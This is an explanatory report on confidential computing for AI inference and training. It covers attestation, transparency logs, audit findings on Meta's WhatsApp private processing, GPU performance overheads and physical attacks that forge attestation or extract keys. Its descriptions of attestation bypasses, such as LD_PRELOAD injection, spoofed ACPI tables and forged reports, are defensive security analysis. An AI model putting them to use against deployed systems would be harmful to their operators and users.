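The developer wrote the loader in the example, so a matching hash is enough for them to identify it. A customer or auditor who didn't write it also needs a link from the hash to source code that somebody has reviewed. Gloria Z argues that in this case everything in the deployment should come from material that the public can audit.

A reproducible build provides this link directly, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to building a container image and packaging that into an image for the TEE. A timestamp or a different compiler version at any stage can change the hash. The reviewer also has to account for third-party parts such as a base image or a language interpreter, since any flaw in them is also inside the TEE.

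CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from Intel's public source with a fixed set of tools and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. It also found that one of the build scripts for attestation firmware reuses an old build environment if one exists, which could produce a different result from the same source.

If a build is not reproducible, a reviewer can compare the compiled program with the source using analysis tools, which is slow, or rely on a signed builder. A signed builder is a build server that compiles reviewed source and signs a statement linking the source version to the image's hash. The verifier then checks one signature instead of rebuilding everything, but anyone who takes over the build server can get malicious code signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a 2016 demonstration in which developers' build tools arrived over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker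 on the network could have altered them.

These checks don't stop a company from publishing a benign image and running a different one for a single victim. A public append-only log makes that harder. The company must enter every released image in the log, and the user's device refuses any image without proof of an entry, so a special image for one user would have to appear where outsiders could find it.

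Meta has Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, run its log for WhatsApp. The user's phone checks the CPU report, then confirms that Cloudflare has signed the hashes of everything the VM loaded. This includes the model, so a different model changes the evidence even if the loader stays the same. Meta keeps the model and system prompts private, but eligible researchers can get the programs. Meta may withhold some images, typically for up to 90 days, while vendors fix flaws they have disclosed to it in confidence.

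Meta notes that this is a simple log without a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders prove that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. Users therefore depend more on Cloudflare to keep old entries intact. Meta also publishes a signed list of withdrawn images every three hours, and each signature is valid for 24 hours. A host could keep a withdrawn image in use for up to about a day by continuing to supply the last list from before the withdrawal.

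In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute from its own chips to Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for this version too. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google machines in the service, to guard against hardware that was tampered with or swapped on the way to the data center. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the two companies also built an open-source host stack that outsiders can inspect.

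Apple alone approves the software that its devices trust. If it approved a harmful image, publishing the image would give researchers a chance to catch it afterwards but would not stop the devices from using it. Apple also said that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview.

Google's own service, Private AI Compute, offers outsiders less to check. *OpenPcc* describes it as hard to verify because the code is closed and there is no binary to inspect. Google's *Private AI Compute technical brief* links to instructions for a published ledger, and Google says that it plans further transparency and that an outside auditor has validated the first release's design. The scope of NCC Group's review (2025) included the code that matches binaries against the transparency log. Users of the service have to rely on the auditor's judgment, whereas Apple's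 and Meta's users can inspect the published programs.

### When the check passes and should not

Meta's published design reflects a review that the security firm Trail of Bits carried out before the service launched. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from that review, eight of them high severity. Several would have let an attacker read messages while the user's phone received valid attestation. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains how.

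After the CPU had taken its measurement, the system loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. One variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load extra code into a program. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to add code that logged every message, without changing the program on disk or the hash in the report. Meta now restricts the characters these settings can contain and rejects dangerous variables, including LD_PRELOAD.

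The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which the hypervisor gives the VM to describe the machine's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have described fake devices with permission to read and write the VM's memory, and the VM would have given them access as it booted. Memory encryption would not have prevented this, because the VM itself would have granted the access. Meta changed the boot process to verify the tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement.

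AMD releases firmware updates that fix known vulnerabilities, and the phone has to reject CPUs without them. The phone used to read the patch level from the attestation report, but compromised firmware can put a false level there. Each AMD CPU signs with a key that depends on its firmware version, and AMD states that version in the key's certificate, so the phone now reads it there.

The report also contained no nonce from the phone. An attacker who broke into one TEE once and stole its connection keys could have reused its report indefinitely on a fake server anywhere. Meta now puts a random value from each connection into the report.

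heise online's *Writing Help*, which summarises this audit and one by NCC Group, adds that the system at first made no security checks on its GPUs. Attestation was also not tied to CPUs that Meta controlled, so a compromised AMD chip elsewhere could have impersonated a Meta server. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised hosts in the external log.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits says that negative testing, which feeds a system bad inputs to see whether it refuses them, could have found many of the issues. For the example job, the developer should change one input at a time, such as a boot setting, a hardware table, a firmware version or a nonce, and confirm that the key server refuses each time.

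Debug mode lets the host inspect a running TEE, so a verifier that overlooks the attestation field for it can undermine the whole deployment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the key server releases the weight key to a TEE in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt the weights outside any TEE. Developers use debug mode for testing, so this can easily happen if a test rule is left in the key server's policy.

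Old software is a risk for a similar reason. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 3 of its loader and moves to version 4, but leaves version 3's hash on the approved list. An attacker who controls the host can start version 3 on a genuine machine, pass attestation and use the flaw to extract the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare this to attackers bringing their own vulnerable enclave. The developer has to remove each version's hash from the list when it retires that version.

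The key server's policy may be the easiest target, because anyone who can edit it can decrypt the weights. If the server runs in the host's cloud, that may include the host's administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest three ways to reduce the risk: logging every release, keeping the server offline except when a model needs to load, and running it inside a TEE so that the key never leaves protected memory. The last option needs persistent storage or another way to recover the key after a restart, which current TEEs do not always provide.

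CENSUS describes an alternative without the server, in which the VM creates its own disk key and ties it to its boot measurements through a virtual TPM. Only the same VM in the same verified state can recover the key. This works without a network connection, but the developer can't withdraw the key if the VM is later compromised.

Evidence from start-up can also become outdated. Meta's VMs check their GPUs only at boot. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate after that, the VM would not detect this until its next boot. Meta reboots its VMs regularly to limit the delay.

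The CPU's launch measurement has a similar limit. If a malformed prompt exploits a bug in the inference program and runs an attacker's code, the measurement doesn't change, because it records only what the VM loaded at launch. A fresh nonce proves that the CPU signed the report recently, but an attacker may have taken over the software since it was measured. Apple replaces its shared inference software after a short time and holds attested keys in a separate VM that takes no outside input, which limits how long an intruder has access and what they can steal.

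### Who the developer still trusts

Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers an encrypted inference service the AI company sells, excludes Cohere and the cloud provider from the parties a customer must trust. The customer must still trust several things, including the CPU and GPU with their firmware, Intel's verification service, the build pipeline and the customer's own computer. The example job's developer must trust much the same things, plus its key server.

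The check relies first on the chip makers' certificate authorities, because every certificate chain ends at one of them. CENSUS notes that Intel has access to the private key that certifies each machine's attestation key. Intel could therefore certify a false quote that passes all the developer's checks, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. NVIDIA signs both the certificates that identify genuine GPUs and the reference values for their firmware, so a verifier has no second source for either. An attacker who extracts a key from a chip can forge reports without the maker's help.

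Apple's software attestation on Google Cloud uses at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one. A developer who rents a standard server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs also relies on two vendors, but each vouches for a different chip, so a false certificate from either one is enough to expose the weights.

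When firmware is closed, a verifier can confirm that it is the version the vendor released, but not what it does. In 2025, CENSUS could not find a way to rebuild Intel's TDX module from source and reproduce its hash, and Google supplied the VM's first firmware without full source code. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs in AI governance.

The verification service is the one dependency that the developer can remove. Intel Trust Authority takes a quote, checks it and returns a signed verdict. Lugani and Narjala present it as an independent verifier for Confidential Space, and it keeps Google from verifying its own machines. But on a server with an Intel CPU, Intel makes the chip, certifies its key and checks its report. CENSUS found a non-malicious bug in the service during testing and advises clients to compare each verdict with the original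 quote. The developer can instead download Intel's certificates and revocation lists and do the whole check on its own key server, so that Intel's certificate authority is the only part of Intel's online infrastructure it has to trust.

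## Estimating the cost in speed and money

Protection starts to add time once the key server releases the key and the weights begin to move. The arithmetic takes almost no extra time, because a GPU computes on plaintext inside its package. *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*, a 2025 conference paper by Yang, Sonji and Jog, compares standard GPU programs run on an H100 with confidential mode on and off. With it on, the programs themselves ran 0.48% longer on average, except for those that relied on unified memory. Data for those programs crosses the encrypted bus page by page as the GPU requests it, and they took about 189 times as long as unprotected programs that copied their data explicitly.

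### Where the time goes

For bulk copies, the CPU encrypts the data in software, using about one core per GPU. Yang and colleagues copied data to the protected H100 at up to 3.03 GB/s, slightly below the 3.36 GB/s at which one core of their Intel CPU could run AES-GCM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a study from the company Confidential.ai, reports about 10 GB/s to a B200 with a newer Intel CPU, whose cores can encrypt up to 13.9 GB/s. Adding threads slowed the copy from 10.2 GB/s with one thread to 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. The speed of a single CPU core therefore matters when a developer chooses a server.

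Starting work on the GPU also takes longer in confidential mode. A model runs as a long series of small GPU programs, and the CPU launches each one with a command. On one B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds (µs) per launch without confidential mode and 15.7 µs with it. With all eight GPUs in confidential mode, a launch took about 31 µs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, a benchmark by the private-inference company Tinfoil, Verma and Drean (2026) found that launches took about twice as long on Hopper GPUs but 3.5 times as long on a Blackwell B300.

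Small copies back to the CPU can slow inference more than large copies to the GPU. After each step, the inference engine (the program that schedules customers' requests on the GPU) must read the tokens the GPU just produced. Ordinarily it starts this copy and prepares the next step while the copy finishes. Verma and Drean explain that in confidential mode, the call that starts the copy can block until the data has passed through the staging buffer. The copy may be only a few kilobytes, but the GPU sits idle while the engine waits.

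Traffic between GPUs also slows down. On four B200s, NVLink encryption reduced the speed of direct copies by 11 to 18%, and a short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. Most of the added delay seems to come from setting up each exchange, in firmware that NVIDIA does not publish, rather than from the encryption. Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 µs per exchange on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is plaintext, and 10 to 15 µs on Blackwell, where it is encrypted.

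### Why long steps hide the cost

Let T be the time one step takes without protection, n the number of launches in it and c the extra time per launch. If the GPU has to wait for every launch, the share of throughput lost is

nc / (T + nc).

Asad and Grunseid tested this on one B200, using the vLLM engine to serve a 9-billion-parameter model to eight requests at once. A step took 4.51 ms without protection and 6.79 ms with it, which reduces throughput by 34%. The 2.28 ms difference matches about 185 launches at 12 µs each. If a larger batch or model made the step take 25 ms with the same number of launches, the loss would be 8%.

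The formula gives the worst case. When each GPU program runs for a long time, the CPU can launch the next one before the GPU needs it, and the delay disappears. In Yang and colleagues' traces, programs with long GPU work took nearly the same time in both modes, while one that made 1,611 short launches slowed down markedly.

An engine can also make fewer launches. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU programs so that one command replays all of them. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid with 181 launches per step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long, but only 1.04 times as long when the whole step was in one graph. Real engines do worse. For example, vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, which produces the 185 launches above.

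The slowdown also depends on how much data moves per calculation. A prompt of 4,096 tokens takes up about 16 KB at four bytes per token, and the GPU does a great deal of arithmetic on it. Image training moves far more data per calculation. When Yang and colleagues trained six image networks in batches of 64 images, protection cut throughput by 24% on average. With batches of 1,024, the reduction was 7.3%.

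### What inference benchmarks found

The most detailed Blackwell results come from Asad and Grunseid, who ran each test twice on one server with eight B200s, with the GPUs' confidential mode and the VM's Intel TDX protection either both on or both off. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters but uses about 6 billion of them for each token. They served 32 requests at a time, each with a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. With protection on, eight GPUs lost 2.8% of their throughput in one set of five repeats and 3.6% in another. Four GPUs lost 1.5%, since fewer GPUs had to combine partial results over encrypted links, and they still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU speed. With answers of only 256 tokens, the eight-GPU loss rose to 14.4%, because reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between GPUs and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer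 is short.

These figures depend on modified software. The unmodified SGLang engine, running an 8-billion-parameter model on one B200, lost 34 to 39%, mostly because of the blocking copy described above. Moving that copy to a separate thread nearly eliminates the loss. A patched engine serving a compressed 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost a median of 1.2% and at most 6.5% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

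*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared protected CPUs with a protected H100. On the H100, vLLM serving the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost 4.4% to 7.5% of its throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer prompts. Protected Intel CPUs lost under 10% on a single processor. For small batches, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs. The CPUs were no longer cheaper at a batch size of 128, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, spread over two processors, took more than 200 ms per token, which is slower than people read. Because of these limits, the example job needs its GPUs.

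In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested one H100 and found larger losses than Chrapek and colleagues had found earlier.

| Test | Hardware and engine | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests | 34–39% |
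| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | Llama 2 7B, various batches | 4.4–7.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | One H100, vLLM | Llama 3 8B, batch of 1 to batch of 128 | About 12% to about 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |

The reported slowdowns differ partly because they use different denominators. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the protected speed, while the table and the other papers calculate the gap relative to the ordinary speed.

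The serving engine explains more of the difference in overhead. Verma and Drean served Gemma 4 31B on one B300 and found that confidential mode added about 1% to the time between tokens with NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, which includes the fix for the blocking copy. With stock vLLM, it added from 30% to over 100% across several models and both GPU generations, with the largest increases when few requests were running. Older tests may show lower overhead partly because their baseline was slower. If an engine never overlaps its copies with computation, confidential mode can't slow it down by preventing that overlap. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of only about 2% for a model that forces SGLang to work this way.

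That leaves the two H100 tests with 7-billion-parameter models, which found overheads of 15% and at most 7.5%. Chrapek and colleagues used an AMD server and fixed batches, while Wang and colleagues used an Intel server and sent requests at a steady rate. Wang's team did not profile its runs, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

Average performance losses can also understate delays near full load. Another test by Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the protected H100 reached its limit at 32 simultaneous requests, while the ordinary one still had some capacity. The median wait for the first token was then 20.8 seconds on the protected GPU and 2.9 seconds on the ordinary one. A developer who plans capacity from a lightly loaded test might not anticipate this delay.

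### Training

GPUs exchange far more data in training than in inference. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own batch. The GPUs then add up their gradients (the proposed corrections to the weights) by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each such sum takes 2(n − 1) rounds. In every round, each GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, for a total of 4(n − 1) encryption and decryption operations per GPU.

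Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, worked out how much training would slow down if GPUs encrypted their exchanges in software. GPT-2-XL, a language model, makes 142 exchanges per training iteration, so on four GPUs each GPU performs 1,704 operations. Iterations took 8.68 times as long on average over six models and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. When the gradients were grouped into fewer, larger exchanges, GPT-2-XL took about three times as long as it did without protection.

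These numbers do not describe hardware that a developer can rent today. Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs because NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for confidential training across several GPUs. They checked the programs on a single H100, which tested traffic between the CPU and the GPU but not between GPUs. NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers do not encrypt NVLink traffic in software.

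| Training run on eight GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 12% |
| Same model, 8-bit, B200 (Asad and Grunseid) | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, small adapter only, B300 (Verma and Drean) | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights, H200 (Verma and Drean) | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, small adapter only, H200 (Verma and Drean) | 32.3% |

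An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the model's own weights stay fixed. Training one takes less arithmetic per step than training the full model but nearly as many launches and exchanges, so the fixed overhead makes up a larger share of the total.

Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole loss of training speed to encrypted traffic between GPUs. That is doubtful as a general explanation, because the H200 GPUs in the table lost about as much speed with unencrypted links. But the two studies used different models and training software, and Verma and Drean ran each configuration only once per mode. For a fine-tuning run on eight current GPUs, a developer could reasonably allow for a 10 to 30% loss of speed, then time a few hundred steps in each mode.

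Jobs that span several servers slow down more. Chrapek and colleagues report that data routed through the CPU is limited to about 3 GB/s, compared with 40 GB/s without protection.

### The example job's bill

The 140 GB of weights load once per start. The table estimates the load time by dividing the size of the weights by the measured copy rates, first for one stream and then for eight GPUs receiving 17.5 GB each at the same time, assuming that every GPU has a free CPU core.

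| Copy to the GPU | Rate | 140 GB in one stream | Eight GPUs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, no protection | 51.6 GB/s | 2.7 s | 0.3 s |
| B300, protected, ordinary (pageable) memory | 15.0 GB/s | 9.3 s | 1.2 s |
| B200, protected | About 10 GB/s | 14 s | 1.8 s |
| B200, protected, lower figure | 3.5 GB/s | 40 s | 5 s |
| H100, protected | 3.03 GB/s | 46 s | 5.8 s |

Both protected B200 rates come from Asad and Grunseid, who do not explain the difference. The type of memory may be responsible. Verma and Drean found that protection slowed copies using pinned memory, which programmers normally lock in place to make transfers faster, from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, slower than ordinary memory. Even 46 seconds hardly matters for a server that runs for a week, but slow copying matters to a developer who swaps models every few minutes or keeps moving customers' working data between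 GPU and main memory.

The lasting cost is throughput. Eight GPUs supply 192 GPU-hours a day. If protection takes away a share L of their throughput, the same work needs an extra

192 × L / (1 − L)

For a job that takes 192 GPU-hours without protection, a 3% loss of throughput, as on the patched B200s, adds 5.9 GPU-hours. A 7.5% loss, the worst H100 result from Chrapek and colleagues, adds 15.6, and the 17.5% loss that Wang and colleagues measured adds 40.7. Stock vLLM with 30% more time between tokens would add about 58. None of these tests ran a 16-bit, 70-billion-parameter model on eight H100s in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA says that this mode offers "full 8-GPU performance", but the developer should use 6 to 58 GPU-hours as its estimate until it has run its own test.

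The provider may also charge more per hour. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists a flat charge per virtual CPU and per GB of memory on top of the ordinary price. The protected H100 machine that Wang and colleagues rented from Google has 26 virtual CPUs and 234 GB of memory, so if the hourly charge is *a* dollars per CPU and *b* dollars per GB, the surcharge is 26*a* + 234*b* dollars per hour. Azure rents matching H100 machines with protection (NCCads_H100_v5) and without it (NCads_H100_v5), so a developer can compare their prices for the same region and contract.

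If the surcharge raises the hourly price by a share s and throughput falls by a share L, the cost per token is multiplied by (1 + s) / (1 − L). With a hypothetical 5% surcharge and a 7.5% throughput loss, each token costs 13.5% more.

Availability can matter more than the surcharge. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, protected H100 machines can be rented only as spot or flex-start instances. These suit a permanent chat service poorly, since Google can reclaim a spot machine at any time. Each machine also has only one H100, which is not enough for the example job at 16 bits.

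### Judging a vendor's figure

NVIDIA advertises 98% of unprotected performance for its confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured similar performance on Blackwell with patched software and long answers, but the figure would badly mislead a developer who runs stock vLLM on a lightly loaded server. Before relying on such a figure, the developer should ask which GPU, software, answer length and server load it was measured with.

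| Question | Why the answer changes the number |
|---|---|
| Which workload? | Answer length, batch size and engine version moved the loss on B200s from about 1% to 39%. |
| Which direction of transfer? | Copies to the GPU determine loading time, while small copies back can stall every step. |
| How many GPUs? | A protected launch took 15.7 µs with one B200 and about 31 µs with eight. |
| Which mode? | Protected PCIe leaves NVLink unencrypted, and a test without a confidential VM leaves out the CPU's share of the cost. |

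If the vendor cannot supply these details, the developer can rent both kinds of machine for an hour, send the same prompts through the same engine at the expected load, and divide the lost throughput by the ordinary machine's throughput.

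## What the evidence is worth when the host can touch the machine

Protection is worthwhile only while the keys that sign attestation reports stay inside the chips. In 2025, academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and modest equipment could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD TEEs, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. Because NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on the confidential VM, someone with such a key could also defeat the GPU check and run AI workloads without protection, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

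All three vendors had already placed at least some physical attacks outside their threat models. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws), and says its server memory encryption offers limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access and no defence against altered or replayed data. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. NVIDIA's response is less clear. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. NVIDIA still describes an attestation service that checks the GPU's report together with measurements from Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, so the service still depends on those CPU technologies.

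In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google published another physical attack, DDRop. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack gave them full control of protected VMs on Intel TDX and let them forge attestation, with a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD again answered that attacks needing physical access are out of scope.

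### What one stolen key undoes

In the example job, the key server releases the weight key once the CPU report and the eight GPU reports pass its checks. A host that holds an attestation key from one genuine Intel chip can sign a report about a confidential VM that does not exist. The host can put the fresh nonce and the expected measurements in that report, so checking them does not expose the forgery.

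A forged report may also show a fully patched machine. Researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. The GPU reports can be genuine even when the CPU report is forged. They show that eight H100s run approved firmware, but only the CPU report identifies the program communicating with them.

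The key server then encrypts the 32-byte weight key for the host, which already stores the encrypted weights and can now read all 140 GB. The same essay describes a similar attack, in which researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received the secret seed that its trusted machines share.

The stolen key need not come from the rented server. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel chip, a key from any such chip in the world will do. Let N be the number of chips it accepts and p the chance that someone has extracted the key of a given one. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one key is loose is

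1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p were one in a million, a figure used only for illustration, the chance would be about 9.5% with 100,000 accepted chips and about one in 500,000 with only the rented server's two CPUs on the list. The developer can therefore greatly reduce this risk by listing the exact machines it will accept. The same list helps an auditor much less, because a firm that wants to cheat can extract the key from one of its own listed chips.

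Log entries also become weaker evidence. A signature shows that somebody held the key, but the signer fills in the date, so someone who steals a key in May can sign an entry dated January. The thief cannot replace the true January entry if the auditor received it, or just its hash, in January. But copying a key leaves no mark in later reports, so the auditor may never learn whether the theft happened in May or the previous autumn. Every entry since a trusted person last had control of the machine is then open to doubt.

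### What revocation can repair

A vendor that learns of a leaked key can revoke the key's certificate, and the key server will then refuse reports signed with that key. This prevents further releases of the weight key and further log entries. It does not protect weights the host has already decrypted, and encrypting the stored copy under a new key does not help because the host no longer needs that copy. Revocation also cannot distinguish true old log entries from false ones, because both have valid signatures from the same key.

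Someone also has to discover the theft, and a careful thief will rarely use the key. The vendor could instead withdraw trust from every chip with the weakness, but few Intel servers could then run a confidential VM. Intel lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 among those the 2025 work covers.

An honest provider can give a suspect Intel server a new identity through a factory reset, which invalidates statements about the old one. The reset doesn't fix the weakness, so anyone who still has access can extract the new key too. NVIDIA fuses a GPU's signing key into the chip during manufacture, so a GPU whose key leaked would probably have to be retired.

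### Flaws that an update closes

Software flaws can be just as damaging, but the vendor can fix them and the verifier can check for the fix. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw in AMD SEV-SNP called Fabricked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, a malicious host could use it to read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge attestation reports without touching the machine. AMD assigned it a CVE number and listed firmware updates for several processor generations.

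Intel has also had to fix flaws in TDX. SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) covers a February advisory on TDX flaws that Intel found with Google, one of which could lead to full compromise. In another 2026 case, Intel released firmware updates for a fault in the TDX module that could let a privileged attacker gain further access.

A firmware update does not make older evidence more reliable. The ETH Zurich team told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public disclosure. Anyone else who knew of the flaw during that time could have forged reports that still look ordinary. Auditors should therefore check the firmware version behind each old log entry against flaws that became known later.

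A verifier cannot rule out the physical attacks by requiring a particular software version. SC Media notes that a simple software patch for DDRop is not feasible because the vulnerability is in the hardware. A fully updated server therefore remains vulnerable.

### Remedies and the attackers they stop

| Remedy | State in late 2026 | Who operates it | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded site | Standard at large cloud providers | The provider | Outsiders and most lone employees |
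| Site inspected by the auditor | Possible, but no standard scheme for AI servers | The auditor or a treaty body | The audited firm, from the first inspection onwards |
| Evidence of location | Uneven across providers | The provider, or outside witnesses | Someone with a genuine chip elsewhere |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-responding enclosure | Exists for some equipment, not standard on rented servers | The owner, or an inspector who seals it | A technician who must leave no trace |
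| Memory encryption with integrity and freshness checks | Integrity is optional on Intel; TDX and SEV-SNP lack freshness | The chip maker builds it; the host enables it | Someone who alters or replays memory |
| Evidence from two vendors | Apple requires it; ordinary rented servers do not offer it | The service's designer | One dishonest or coerced vendor |
| Open root of trust | Published designs, with some in commercial products | Chip makers, with outside reviewers | A vendor hiding a flaw in the design |

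*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compares the evidence that the big cloud providers offer about where a VM runs. AWS and Azure each sign evidence that a VM runs in their cloud. Google Cloud provided no such signature for a standard Intel confidential VM, though Google was working on linking the attestation reports to its own machines. The registry of hosts that Google now documents appears to be the result.

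Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement may give smaller hosting companies a common way to show which processors they control. Under it, an operator signs the identity of each of its processors. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the essay appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent for SEV-SNP. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE projects, uses human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. The witnesses have to check processors one by one, so the method does not scale well.

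Knowing which machine is answering is also relevant to a weakness that Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his colleagues found in attested connections. A client can verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects systems including Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp.

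A location signature is only as trustworthy as the operator that signs it. It stops an outsider whose chip is outside the named data centre, but an employee inside can take a key from a machine on the approved list. If the audited firm signs for its own building, the signature gives the auditor no independent evidence.

A seal that the auditor applies to the enclosure will not stop somebody from stealing the weights overnight, but it can show roughly when the log stopped being reliable. The seal has to cover the memory modules as well as the processor. Each repair, such as installing the spare GPU in the earlier example, means opening the case and resealing it in front of a witness.

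Chip makers are starting to build tamper detection into the package. AMD has announced Versal chips with a second layer of silicon that covers the back of the processor, monitors for physical attacks and prevents the chip from starting if someone removes the layer. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD does not call the chips tamper-proof. These adaptive chips are for uses such as defence and networking, so they will not protect the example job's server. For some older chips of this type, AMD advises customers at high risk to consider protective coatings or an enclosure that responds to tampering.

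Better memory encryption would address the problem closer to its source. Integrity checks let a processor detect altered data, and adding freshness checks lets it also detect replays. A message counter gives the GPU freshness on the bus, but main memory needs a counter for every small block, because the processor can read the blocks in any order. At 8 bytes per 64-byte block, 140 GB of weights in the VM's memory would need 17.5 GB of counters. These do not fit on the processor, so they must sit in the same exposed memory, under a tree of hashes whose root stays on the chip. Each read may then require several more to check the path to the root.

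Intel says an optional integrity mode in its memory encryption can provide additional protection. Integrity checks alone don't prevent replay, because an old block with its old check value still passes. They also don't detect a tap that reads data without altering it, so the designer has to strengthen the secrecy of the encryption as well.

### Two vendors and open designs

Requiring evidence from two vendors, as Apple does, helps an auditor who wants correct results. The auditor can run the same declared request on an Intel machine and an AMD machine, and if one returns a false answer, the results will differ. But a second machine that holds the weights makes them harder to keep secret, because it is one more place to steal them from. The Ritual engineer makes the same point about adding operators in general, and notes that splitting a secret so that no single machine holds it is slower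 and uses more network traffic.

Using two vendors also helps less when they share a weakness. The 2025 work covered both Intel and AMD, so a firm that can extract a key from one may be able to extract one from the other. Gloria Z's objection to relying on vendors from a single country is hard to meet with today's servers, since Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in California.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for the root of trust, the first for a security chip and the second for a block that chip makers can build into a larger processor. Gloria Z cites them as evidence that outsiders can review such hardware, and notes that some open designs have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks. Reviewers can look for a backdoor in the published design, but they cannot easily tell whether the factory built that design, because manufacturing and the supply chain remain opaque.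 An open root of trust also leaves main memory as exposed as before.

Even if a chip's design is open, others may still know its key. Gloria Z suggests physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny variations in each piece of silicon, so the manufacturer does not have to generate and install one. The Trustless TEE Initiative is researching a signing chip of this kind and ways to inspect finished chips without destroying them. The signing-chip programme alone is due to take four years.

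### How much a guarded hall is worth

Many engineers regard physical attacks as impractical in a large provider's data centre. The Ritual engineer describes Google's armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and leave with the data, and several people would probably notice. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple. She argues that no provider would order staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. She thinks the technology's purpose is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that removing the host from the trust boundary is a bad goal.

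KU Leuven, whose team helped develop one of the 2025 attacks, says an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard and a module costing less than 50 euros. The guards therefore have to prevent even brief visits by insiders.

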